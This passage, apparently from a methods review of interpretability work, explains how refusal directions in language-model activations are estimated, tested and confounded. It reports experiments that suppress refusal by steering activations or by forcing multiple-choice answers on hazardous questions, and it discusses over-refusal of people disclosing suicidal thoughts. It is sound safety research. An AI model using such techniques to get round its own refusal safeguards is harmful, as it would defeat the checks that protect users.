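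Its expected value depends on the true distance L between the class means and on the noise in the estimate. Write T for the within-class variance added up over all entries of the activation. With N prompts per class, each class mean has an error variance of T/N, so their difference has an error variance of V = 2T/N, and

cosine between two independent estimates ≈ L² / (L² + V)

The cosine between one estimate and the true direction is the square root of this. Take the class gap of 12 from the running example and, to keep the arithmetic simple, activations with 4,096 independent entries that each have a standard deviation of 1:

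| Prompts per class | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the true direction | Class gap on the same prompts | Class gap on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 20.0 | 7.2 |
| 128 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 512 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

An unstable direction therefore inflates the score gap between classes on the prompts used to compute it and shrinks the gap on all other prompts.

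The noise variance V falls in proportion to 1/N. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* found roughly the same rate for trained classifiers and for mean differences, in models of images, tables and text. It used a fixed set of concept examples, varied the number of random comparison examples from 10 to 300, and computed 50 directions at each size. Ten times as many comparison examples cut the variance to about a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Mean differences gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computing. Because the concept examples were fixed, the experiment measured only the noise from the comparison examples. A refusal direction also contains noise from the sample of harmful prompts, which adding harmless prompts does not reduce.

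Real refusal directions can be much more stable than the ones in the table. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 benign ones, and computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B each time. Within a category of refusal, the average cosine between these directions was 0.96 to 0.99. Overlap between the samples explains part of this in the smaller categories, such as hate speech, which had only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14. But the cosine was also 0.98 for WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with more than 400 prompts of each kind. Between categories, such as requests for help with a crime and requests too incomplete to answer, cosines were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, so a very stable direction can still be specific to one kind of refusal.

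The bootstrap is an alternative to splitting the prompts. It draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, then recomputes the direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) did this 64 times with 256 prompts. The cosines stayed above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B, where the effects of interventions were also unstable.

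Bootstrap cosines are higher than those from separate halves because the resampled sets share prompts. Even if the classes did not differ, bootstrap directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other and about 0.7 with the direction from the full set. A bootstrap cosine of 0.7 to 0.8 is therefore weak evidence of stability.

The same procedure gives an error range for the score. For each resampled set, one recomputes the direction, scores a separate group of test prompts, and records the separation d′ or the score of a particular prompt. The middle 95% of the results shows how much they depend on the prompts used to compute the direction. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a related check on Llama 3.1 8B with five sets of prompts. The directions had an average cosine of 0.94 with one another. The average cosine score was 0.298 when the direction and the test prompts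 came from the same set, and 0.287 when they came from different sets.

Scores that count how many prompts fall on one side of a threshold can stay noisy even when the direction is stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* studied one such score, the share of examples for which moving along a concept's direction pushes the model towards a given class. The variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew, because examples close to the threshold kept switching sides. The paper recommends averaging such scores over several separate samples. Zhao and colleagues' measure, the share of prompts with a positive cluster score, could also stay noisy as N grows.

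### Refusal rates at each score

A stable score may still have little to do with refusal. To check whether refusals become more common as the score rises, one can generate replies to several hundred prompts, label each reply as a refusal or an answer, group the prompts into bins by score, and plot the refusal rate in each bin. With 50 prompts in a bin and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so small dips between neighbouring bins could easily be chance.

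It is best to draw separate curves for harmful and harmless prompts. A single curve for both will rise for any score that tends to be higher on harmful prompts, because models refuse those prompts more often. The harder test is whether models refuse higher-scoring harmful prompts more often than lower-scoring ones.

The labels should come from full replies. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead used the log-probability that Llama 3.2 3B begins its reply with "I can't", which takes less compute. About 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled replies began this way, but the log-probability separated refusals from other replies with an AUC of only 0.764. A refusal score that correlates strongly with this log-probability may therefore be a much weaker measure of refusal itself.

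In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal direction predicts refusals in a setting very different from the prompts used to compute it. They studied replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can do harm. They computed mean-difference directions from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of which concerned suicide or self-harm, and left out the five largest coordinates at each layer. In all six models, the directions separated new harmful and harmless instructions with an AUC of at least 0.97.

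The same directions were less reliable at predicting which disclosures a model would refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the dataset and on how broadly Goel and colleagues defined refusal. In Phi-4-mini, it was between 0.68 and 0.90. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.49 on one dataset, no better than chance, but that figure is based on only 20 refusals. So a score that separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly may not predict refusal well.

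An AUC also doesn't measure the shape of the curve. Suppose the log-odds of refusal rise by 1 for each unit of projection and the refusal rate is 50% at a projection of 10. The rates at projections of 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 would be 0.2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. The step from 4 to 7 adds about 4.5 percentage points, while the step from 7 to 10 adds 45. The curve has to flatten at the ends because a rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Plotting the log-odds instead of the rate removes this effect. If that plot is a straight line, equal steps in the score multiply the odds of refusal by equal amounts, but if it bends, they don't.

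Goel and colleagues provide evidence of such bends, though from added shifts instead of naturally occurring scores. They gave two models guidance on replying to disclosures, which had made refusals rare in most cases, and then added increasing multiples of the refusal vector to the activations. The table shows the percentage of 200 posts that each model refused, for posts from Reddit and from X:

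| Multiple added | Phi-4-mini, Reddit | Phi-4-mini, X | Llama 3.1 8B, Reddit | Llama 3.1 8B, X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 44.5 | 68.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 94.5 | 70.5 | 23.0 | 70.0 |

On the X posts, Phi-4-mini's refusal rate jumped with the first step and then levelled off, while Llama's barely moved until the last step. Converting the rates to log-odds does not make either curve straight, since the three steps raise Phi-4-mini's log-odds by 2.3, 0 and 0.1, and Llama's by about 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8. Damage to the model may explain part of Phi-4-mini's levelling off, because at the largest shift about three quarters of its replies to the X posts were degenerate, meaning they were largely repeated words or non-letters. Llama produced no degenerate replies to these posts, so its jump is harder to attribute to such damage.

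### Random directions, shuffled labels and text-only classifiers

The AUCs of a few hundred random directions are a better baseline than 0.5, because any direction will separate harmful from harmless prompts to some extent if their activations differ enough. A random direction captures only a small part of the class gap, but also only a small part of the spread. In the example with 4,096 independent entries, a typical random direction would have an AUC of about 0.54, counting whichever sign works better. The stability that Joad and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 9B implies a much larger gap relative to the spread. With their WildGuardMix prompts, the formula for the cosine between two estimates gives an L of about 1.9√T. About half of all random directions would then reach an AUC of 0.82 or more, so an AUC of 0.85 would be unimpressive in that model.

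Shuffling the labels tests the method of finding a direction. One assigns the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random, computes a direction as before, and scores new prompts. The AUC should average 0.5, and repeating the shuffle many times shows how much it varies by chance. The scored prompts must be new because even a meaningless direction can separate the prompts used to compute it. In the example with 4,096 independent entries and 128 prompts per class, such a direction would have a d′ of about 8 and a perfect AUC on those prompts by chance alone.

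Neither control can detect a direction that follows wording, because a difference in wording is a real difference between the two sets. To check for this, one can train a classifier on the text alone, for example on counts of words and short phrases, and compare its performance with the score's.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such simple text classifiers performed about as well as probes on new prompts from the training datasets. They withdrew the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure, posted a corrected version in December, and published the work in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

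Wang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using activations from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval. With last-layer activations, the classifiers were at least 99.5% accurate on new prompts from these two datasets. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, their accuracy was 34% for Gemma, 42% for Llama and 43% for Qwen. Even with first-layer activations, which reflect little more than the words themselves, accuracy on the original datasets was 94% to 98%.

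Wang and colleagues also used a language model to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones of similar form, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the sentence structure. The new prompts were harmless, but probes on Gemma flagged most of them as harmful, classifying only about 23% to 30% correctly. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about how harmful prompts are phrased. All three models did better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, answering correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets.

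The drop in accuracy on AdvBench does not by itself show that the probe stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy there is the share of prompts that score above the probe's threshold. If all scores on new datasets were lower by the same amount, accuracy could collapse without any change in the ranking. The rewritten prompts are stronger evidence that the ranking failed, because they keep the phrasing and change only the meaning.

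Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe can learn to ignore phrasing only if the training prompts vary phrasing independently of harmfulness. Equal performance also doesn't prove that a probe and a word-count classifier use the same information. The two are easiest to tell apart on pairs of prompts that share most of their words but differ in harmfulness. A score that reflects harmfulness should distinguish the prompts in each pair, while a word-count classifier will do poorly.

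### Shifting activations by an observed amount

Even after these controls, a score might rise with the refusal rate only because both depend on something else. Researchers test for this by shifting activations along the direction and checking how the replies change. But a large enough shift can make very different directions look equally effective. Joad and colleagues shifted Gemma 2 9B's activations along 11 directions, each from a different set of prompts. Many of the directions had cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet each made the model refuse at least 92% of the test prompts, harmful and benign alike.

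Goel and colleagues used a shift whose size they had observed. They collected 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 posts from SH-Detection, a dataset of social-media posts about self-harm, and 243 posts about self-harm from X. Eight models replied to the posts with and without a protocol, developed with clinicians, that told them to acknowledge the person's distress, check on their safety and point them to human help. For the Reddit posts, the prompt with the protocol also stated a level of risk based on a classifier's labels. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply was a refusal, counting replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered generic sympathy as refusals.

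The intervention used Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the two open models that refused most often. Guidance lowered the refusal projection by about 2 to 4 baseline standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and by 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama, depending on the layer and dataset. The baseline standard deviation measures how much the projections vary across the posts without guidance. Since the posts all concern similar subjects, this variation is probably smaller than it would be across ordinary requests, which would make the shifts look larger.

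For each model and dataset, the researchers averaged this decrease at one layer and called it g. They subtracted g from the activations when the model had no guidance, and added it back when the model had guidance. As a control, they applied shifts of the same size in a random direction. The test posts were all those that a model had refused, plus an equal number that it had engaged with. This gave 646, 626 and 138 posts for Phi-4-mini and 388, 284 and 92 for Llama. The percentages of refusals were:

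| | Phi-4-mini: Reddit | SH-Detection | X | Llama 3.1 8B: Reddit | SH-Detection | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.3 | 37.4 | 39.9 | 34.0 | 29.6 | 39.1 |
| No guidance, minus g | 15.2 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 23.9 |
| No guidance, minus random shift | 32.8 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 31.7 | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| Guidance | 1.7 | 18.5 | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Guidance, plus g | 10.5 | 47.0 | 52.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
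| Guidance, plus random shift | 1.1 | 6.5 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Half of the test posts had received a refusal the first time, but only 30% to 40% did when the model replied again without any shift, as the first row shows. The researchers generated these new replies because, if they had compared the shifted replies with the original ones, the shift would have appeared to cause this drop.

In Phi-4-mini, refusals followed the shift in both directions, and random shifts did not reproduce the pattern. This is good evidence that the projection measures something that affects refusal. But the same g had very different effects in different conditions. On the Reddit posts, subtracting it lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, but adding it back under guidance raised the rate by only 9 points. On SH-Detection, adding it back raised the rate by 28.5 points, to well above the level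 without guidance. The effect was also less specific to the direction at a second layer, which the researchers selected without using any disclosures. There, subtracting g lowered the refusal rate on Reddit posts from 35.3% to 18.7%, but a random shift also lowered it to 24.0%.

Llama's results are less clear. Goel and colleagues write that random shifts reduced refusal about as much as subtracting g did. Their figures support this for explicit refusals. On the Reddit posts, subtracting g reduced these from 18.6% to 6.2%, and a random shift reduced them to 7.7%. But when all kinds of refusal are counted, subtracting g had a much larger effect on the Reddit posts than a random shift did, as the table shows.

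Adding g back under guidance did not restore Llama's refusals on any dataset. The researchers suggest that guidance also changes the model in ways that the refusal projection does not capture. In addition, Llama's refusal rate under guidance stayed close to zero until the added multiple of the refusal vector was large, so a shift of size g may have been too small to reach the steep part of the curve. The null result therefore does not show that the direction has no effect in Llama.

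The experiment also distinguishes refusal from reply quality. Goel and colleagues checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking signs of suicide risk or giving inaccurate information about sources of help. When they subtracted g from Phi-4-mini's activations on the Reddit posts, refusals fell by more than half, but the share of replies with at least one fault rose from 44.7% to 57.4%. Guidance reduced that share to 2.9%, and the share was still only 3.7% after they added g back.

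## Comparing prompts: length, token position, format and kind of request

Even at the same layer of the same model, prompt B can have a higher refusal score than prompt A without making the model more likely to refuse. The score may be higher because B is longer, asks for a different form of answer, or calls for a different kind of refusal. A fair comparison requires keeping these factors fixed or measuring how much each changes the score.

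### How length changes a score

The effect of length depends on which tokens the score uses. Some scores average the projection over every token in the prompt, and others take the highest value. Most refusal scores use the projection at a single token near the end.

Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Take a harmful request of 20 tokens, and suppose that its tokens have an average projection of 16, that harmless tokens have an average of 4, and that both vary with a standard deviation of 3. On its own, the request averages 16. If someone pastes it into a harmless document, so that the whole prompt has 1,000 tokens, the average becomes

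(20 × 16 + 980 × 4) / 1,000 = 4.24

This is only 0.24 above the average for a harmless document, although the request is the same. Averages over more tokens also vary less, which partly offsets the smaller gap. If the tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is 3/√1,000, or about 0.095, so the prompt is still 2.5 standard deviations above the harmless average. But the gap shrinks in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation shrinks only with its square root. At 900,000 tokens, the gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no threshold would reliably separate the prompt from a harmless document.

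Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer prompt gives more chances for one token to score high by accident. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 draws it lies 3.24 above, and for 900,000 about 4.84. The table shows what this does to the scores in the example:

| Tokens in the prompt | Average, harmless prompt | Average, with the 20 harmful tokens | Maximum, harmless prompt |
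|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4.24 | 13.7 |
| 900,000 | 4 | 4.0003 | 18.5 |

The highest-scoring token in the harmful request would score about 21.6 on average. A researcher using 20-token prompts might therefore set the threshold at 15.6, halfway between 9.6 and 21.6. That threshold would flag 0.1% of harmless 20-token prompts, 5% of harmless 1,000-token prompts, and nearly every harmless 900,000-token prompt.

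Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems at Google DeepMind. They built probes that read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes learned only from short inputs. The long test prompts surrounded a request with code from public repositories and ran to as many as 1,040,000 tokens. Each probe used one threshold for all lengths:

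| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, trained as a weighted average | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum, trained as a maximum | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
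| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, but a change in the requests could hardly explain differences this large.

The weighted average comes from an attention probe, which learns to give more weight to relevant tokens. Its weights add up to 1, so a long prompt can still dilute the signal. If each of the 20 harmful tokens got 148 times the weight of a harmless one, together they would receive 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues write that this kind of probe triggers too often on long inputs, but in their results it flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks.

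The method in the last row of the table takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and keeps the highest. In the worked example, an unweighted ten-token average has a standard deviation of only 0.95, so even among 900,000 harmless tokens the highest window would average about 8.5. That is well below the average of 16 for a window inside the harmful request. Training on long inputs also worked, with 1.3% of long attacks missed and 1.2% of long harmless prompts flagged, but it took 22 times as much compute.

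Inflation also depends on how the probe was trained. A probe trained on ten-token windows flagged only 1.9% of long harmless prompts when Kramár and colleagues took the maximum over tokens. But a method that detects attacks at any length may still be unsuitable for comparing strength, because the highest window score also tends to rise with length. The same is true of scores that keep the highest cosine in a sentence, such as Shafran and colleagues' concept score.

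Prompt length can affect even a score from a single token, because each attention head divides a fixed total weight among the tokens it can use. A longer prompt leaves less weight for the request unless the head concentrates its weight there. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that in Qwen3 14B, the refusal projection of harmful requests fell as the preceding reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, while that of harmless requests hardly changed.

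A change like this may be real, because length also affects how models behave. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that the refusal rates of AI agents shifted unpredictably with the amount of added text, and rose considerably in some models. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), models declined to answer questions with false premises more often as the context grew. Correcting a last-token score for length could therefore remove a real difference in refusal.

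### Testing for a length effect

The most direct test is to place the same harmful and harmless requests in neutral text of several lengths. The harmless prompts give a baseline for each length. In the example above, a maximum of 14 is well above the baseline of 9.6 for a 20-token prompt, but close to the baseline of 13.7 for a 1,000-token prompt. Generating replies at each length also shows whether the refusal rate changes. If only the score changes, subtracting the baseline is reasonable, but if both change, length probably affects refusal itself.

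With an existing collection of prompts, one can only check whether scores correlate with length, and a correlation across the whole collection can mislead. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, gives an example from research on social bias. The study examined a score meant to identify attention heads responsible for biased answers. The score seemed to track the length of the reply instead, so Alam asked the same 60 questions with four different instructions. Over all 220 replies that could be labelled, the correlation between score and length was −0.758. Within each instruction it looked quite different:

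| Instruction | Replies | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 60 | −0.679 |
| Reason step by step | 40 | +0.224 |
| Explain in detail | 60 | −0.277 |
| Answer in one short sentence | 60 | −0.025 |

The correlation reversed for one instruction, was near zero for another, and stayed strongly negative for direct answers. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between the instructions, which alone explained 64% of the variance in the score, compared with 43% for length. The instructions that produced the shortest replies (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) both raised the score, while the one that produced replies of about 165 tokens lowered it, so the differences between instructions did not follow length.

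The short answers varied in length by only about 6 tokens, which makes any correlation with length hard to detect. They are therefore weaker evidence against the length explanation than Alam suggests by treating them as decisive. The direct answers are also inconclusive. In the original data, replies that chose a social group tended to be short and replies that declined tended to be long, so the effects of length and content were almost impossible to separate.

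The study measured the length of replies, not prompts, and did not concern refusal, but the same mistake is easy to make with refusal scores. Suppose one dataset contains blunt requests of about 20 tokens with an average projection of 14, and another contains role-play prompts of about 200 tokens with an average of 8. Pooling them would produce a strong negative correlation between length and projection even if length made no difference within either dataset. Researchers should therefore compute the correlation separately for each dataset and format, and for harmful and harmless prompts.

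### Token position in reasoning models

Harmfulness and refusal are clearest at different tokens, so comparing two prompts requires measuring both at the same token position and layer. In models that reason before they reply, the end of the prompt may be too early to measure refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the prompt alone determines refusal in four open models. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five reasoning traces, and five replies from each trace. Another model rated every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the prompt alone determined the outcome, ratings would vary no more between replies from different traces than between replies from the same trace.

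In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation of the ratings averaged 0.212 for a given prompt and 0.108 for a given reasoning trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused. The 0.045 is low because GPT-OSS-20B usually refused or answered a given prompt consistently, whatever the reasoning, so a score from the end of the prompt could still predict many of its refusals.

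Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome became fixed. They chose prompts for which different traces led to opposite outcomes, kept the beginning of a trace, and had the model regenerate the rest ten times. In the DeepSeek model, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. In GPT-OSS, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Because the researchers chose prompts with varying outcomes, the result doesn't show that most refusals depend on the opening sentence.

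For their own refusal directions, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged activations either over the template tokens at the end of the prompt or over the whole reasoning trace. The second average includes information that isn't available when the prompt ends, but it brings back the problem of length, because traces can be short or very long. Reading only the last token before the reply would avoid averaging over the trace. With either the trace average or the last token, the score depends on which trace was sampled, so a researcher comparing two prompts should sample several traces for each and compare the average scores.

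### The same question in two formats

The required answer format can change a prompt's score even when the subject stays the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares two versions of questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The original questions are multiple choice and require a single letter as the answer. The open-ended versions omit the options and are reworded where necessary.

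In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave ten sampled open-ended replies to each question. Questions that the model refused at least six times had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 at layer 11. In multiple-choice form, the same questions averaged 0.035 to 0.038, and the model almost always answered with a letter. Ordinary harmless prompts averaged about 0.03, and a reference set of harmful prompts about 0.34.

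The paper describes this as roughly a threefold reduction, measuring from zero. The open-ended questions differed from the harmless average by about 0.085 and the multiple-choice versions by less than 0.01, so the multiple-choice format removed roughly nine tenths of the difference.

Asking for a letter as the answer could lower every prompt's cosine by the same amount, and the harmless reference doesn't rule this out unless it includes harmless multiple-choice questions. Comparing the hazardous questions with one another gives better evidence against a uniform shift. In the open-ended version, questions that the model refused more often had higher cosines. This pattern disappeared in the multiple-choice version, but a uniform shift would have preserved it.

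The instruction to answer with a letter had a much larger effect than the presence of options. For 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the paper measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of this model's refusals. With the options but no instruction about the answer's form, the probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 in all three wordings tested, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a reply of one letter from A to D cannot begin with "I", so the fall in the cosine is important additional evidence.

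The geometric result is much weaker for Qwen3 8B, where the cosines were close to zero in both formats and only 67 questions met the criterion for refusal. Formatting also affects models differently. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often at their longest contexts when the text was in prose or Markdown than when it was in plain text or tables. Claude Haiku and Qwen 27B showed the opposite pattern at shorter contexts. Researchers therefore can't correct for format with a fixed adjustment taken from another model, and should score harmless prompts in every format they use.

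### A different refusal can look like a weaker one

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 such categories in Gemma 2 9B, most of them against the same set of harmless prompts, so we can calculate how one category would score on another's direction. The class gap on that direction is the length of the category's own mean difference multiplied by the cosine between the two directions.

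Suppose that every category has a gap of 12 along its own direction. The table uses the measured cosines to show the gap along a direction built from WildGuardMix, the general safety dataset:

| Kind of request | Cosine with the safety direction | Gap along the safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.734 | 8.8 |
| Hate speech | 0.695 | 8.3 |
| Professional advice | 0.511 | 6.1 |
| Tasks the model cannot do | 0.297 | 3.6 |
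| Treating the model as a person | 0.234 | 2.8 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.127 | 1.5 |

By this score, incomplete requests would seem to activate refusal less than a fifth as much as hate speech, although in the example both have the same gap when each is measured along its own direction.

Harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses can have the same problem. Joad and colleagues built a direction from harmless requests alone, subtracting the answered ones from the refused ones, and it had a cosine of about 0.10 with the usual direction. A low projection on the usual direction is therefore poor evidence that the model will probably answer a harmless request.

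Behavioural tests also suggest that a safety direction only partly captures refusals unrelated to safety. When the group suppressed such a direction in Gemma, the model stopped refusing the test requests about crime and hate speech, but it still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety.

The reason the directions differ is less clear. Joad and colleagues argue that the directions mainly reflect the model's reason for refusing, not the prompt's topic. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and found that every category covered many of them. But two categories can cover the same topics in different proportions, and their prompts can also be worded differently.

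A second test used prompts rewritten to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Adding the directions from these rewritten prompts to Gemma's activations changed the reasons it gave for refusing on 50 harmful test prompts. The clearest change came from rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, which raised refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26. Three other rewrites raised refusals with the intended reason by only 4 to 7, and two had no such effect. These results support some role for the reason for refusing, but they don't show that it explains most of the difference.

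The cosines also seem to depend partly on the choice of prompts, as well as on the kind of refusal. The safety directions from two datasets, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, had a cosine of 0.663. The CoCoNot safety direction was slightly more similar to CoCoNot's direction for tasks the model cannot do (0.692), but it was closer still to the hate speech and crime directions from a third dataset (0.876 and 0.885).

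When a comparison covers several kinds of request, researchers can report each prompt's projection onto several refusal directions, or onto a single direction built from equal numbers of prompts of each kind. The single direction gives one score per prompt, but that score will still be weighted toward the kinds of refusal that have the most in common with the others.

### Matching the prompts

Matched prompts keep the topic and wording as similar as possible while changing the feature of interest. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) created 213 sets of four matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one template, the user asks how to find a target's phone number. The model should refuse because it cannot know the answer if the target is fictional, or for safety reasons if the target is real and sensitive. Each of these two prompts has a control,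 minimally edited to make the request answerable or benign.

The group examined Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with a version of each that it had trained further on both kinds of refusal. It kept a set only if all six models refused the two prompts they should refuse and answered both controls. For each kind of refusal, it subtracted the control's activation from the refused prompt's activation and averaged the differences:

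d = average of (refused prompt − its control)

This average equals the mean of all refused prompts minus the mean of all controls, so pairing the prompts in the calculation does not change the direction. The benefit comes from choosing controls with similar wording, which keeps much of the topic out of the difference. This could have helped in the Qwen3 1.7B study of factual questions, where the raw mean difference picked up the topic of the refused questions.

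With matched controls, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. This is much higher than the 0.13 to 0.31 between WildGuardMix safety and the four non-safety categories in Joad's study, which suggests that unmatched prompts can exaggerate the differences between kinds of refusal. The comparison is inexact because Son and colleagues reported the cosine at the layer where the two directions were most similar, and studied a different kind of non-safety refusal.

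They also tested whether shared templates could account for the similarity. In every model and at every layer, the activations of the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than those of the two controls. This rules out the idea that refused prompts look alike merely because they share a template, but the directions could still be similar because the edits were similar. For instance, if both edits replaced a specific target with a more familiar one, both directions would contain that change.

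Even well-matched directions are not interchangeable. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly. These figures depend on the probes' thresholds as well as their directions, so they don't show exactly how much of the signal transfers, but they do show that the choice of training prompts can make one kind of refusal look weaker than the other.

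Pairing also makes a comparison of scores more precise. Suppose projections have a standard deviation of 3 and the scores of matched prompts have a correlation of 0.8. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of

3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 1.9

For two unrelated prompts, the standard deviation of the difference would be 4.2. With 50 matched pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.27, compared with 0.60 for 50 unmatched pairs. Reaching the same precision with unmatched prompts would take five times as many.

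Matching prompts on topic and wording does not by itself separate harmfulness from refusal. In the sets that Son and colleagues kept, the models refused every safety prompt and answered every control, so the safety direction may reflect either harmfulness or refusal.

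## Comparing layers: growing activations and layer normalisation

A prompt's refusal projection often rises steeply across layers, and much of that rise can come from activations usually getting longer with depth. At the same cosine with the refusal direction, an activation eight times as long has a projection eight times as large, so a larger projection at a later layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more inclined to refuse.

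### How fast activations grow, and why

In 2023, two researchers measured this growth in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. Activations grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. At that rate, they would become roughly eight times as long over 48 layers (1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3). The researchers tentatively suggested that this happens because layer normalisation makes old content hard to erase. To cancel a component of the residual stream, a layer has to add its exact negative, but the layer works on a rescaled copy that doesn't show how large the component is. It is easier to add slightly larger new content, which reduces the old content's share of the total.

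Activations would get longer even without this mechanism. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so the stream has a length of 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. To change the stream much, a later layer has to produce an output about as long as the stream itself, and these longer outputs speed up the growth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream grows unless layer outputs systematically oppose it. In its experiments, activations in standard models became up to 120 times as long as in a redesigned model.

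Many newer models do cancel some of their own content. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the 2023 explanation may fit the model it came from better than current ones. Opposition of this size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Two outputs of length 1 with a cosine of −0.2 add up to a length of 1.26, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles.

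The growth rate varies between models. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) found that the average activation length in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, rose from 25.9 at layer 2 to 131.9 at layer 28, or about 6.5% per layer. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (Shin, 2026) found that the median in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 40.8 at layer 7 to 547.3 at layer 28, or about 13% per layer. Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 28.1 at layer 24, less than Qwen's at layer 7.

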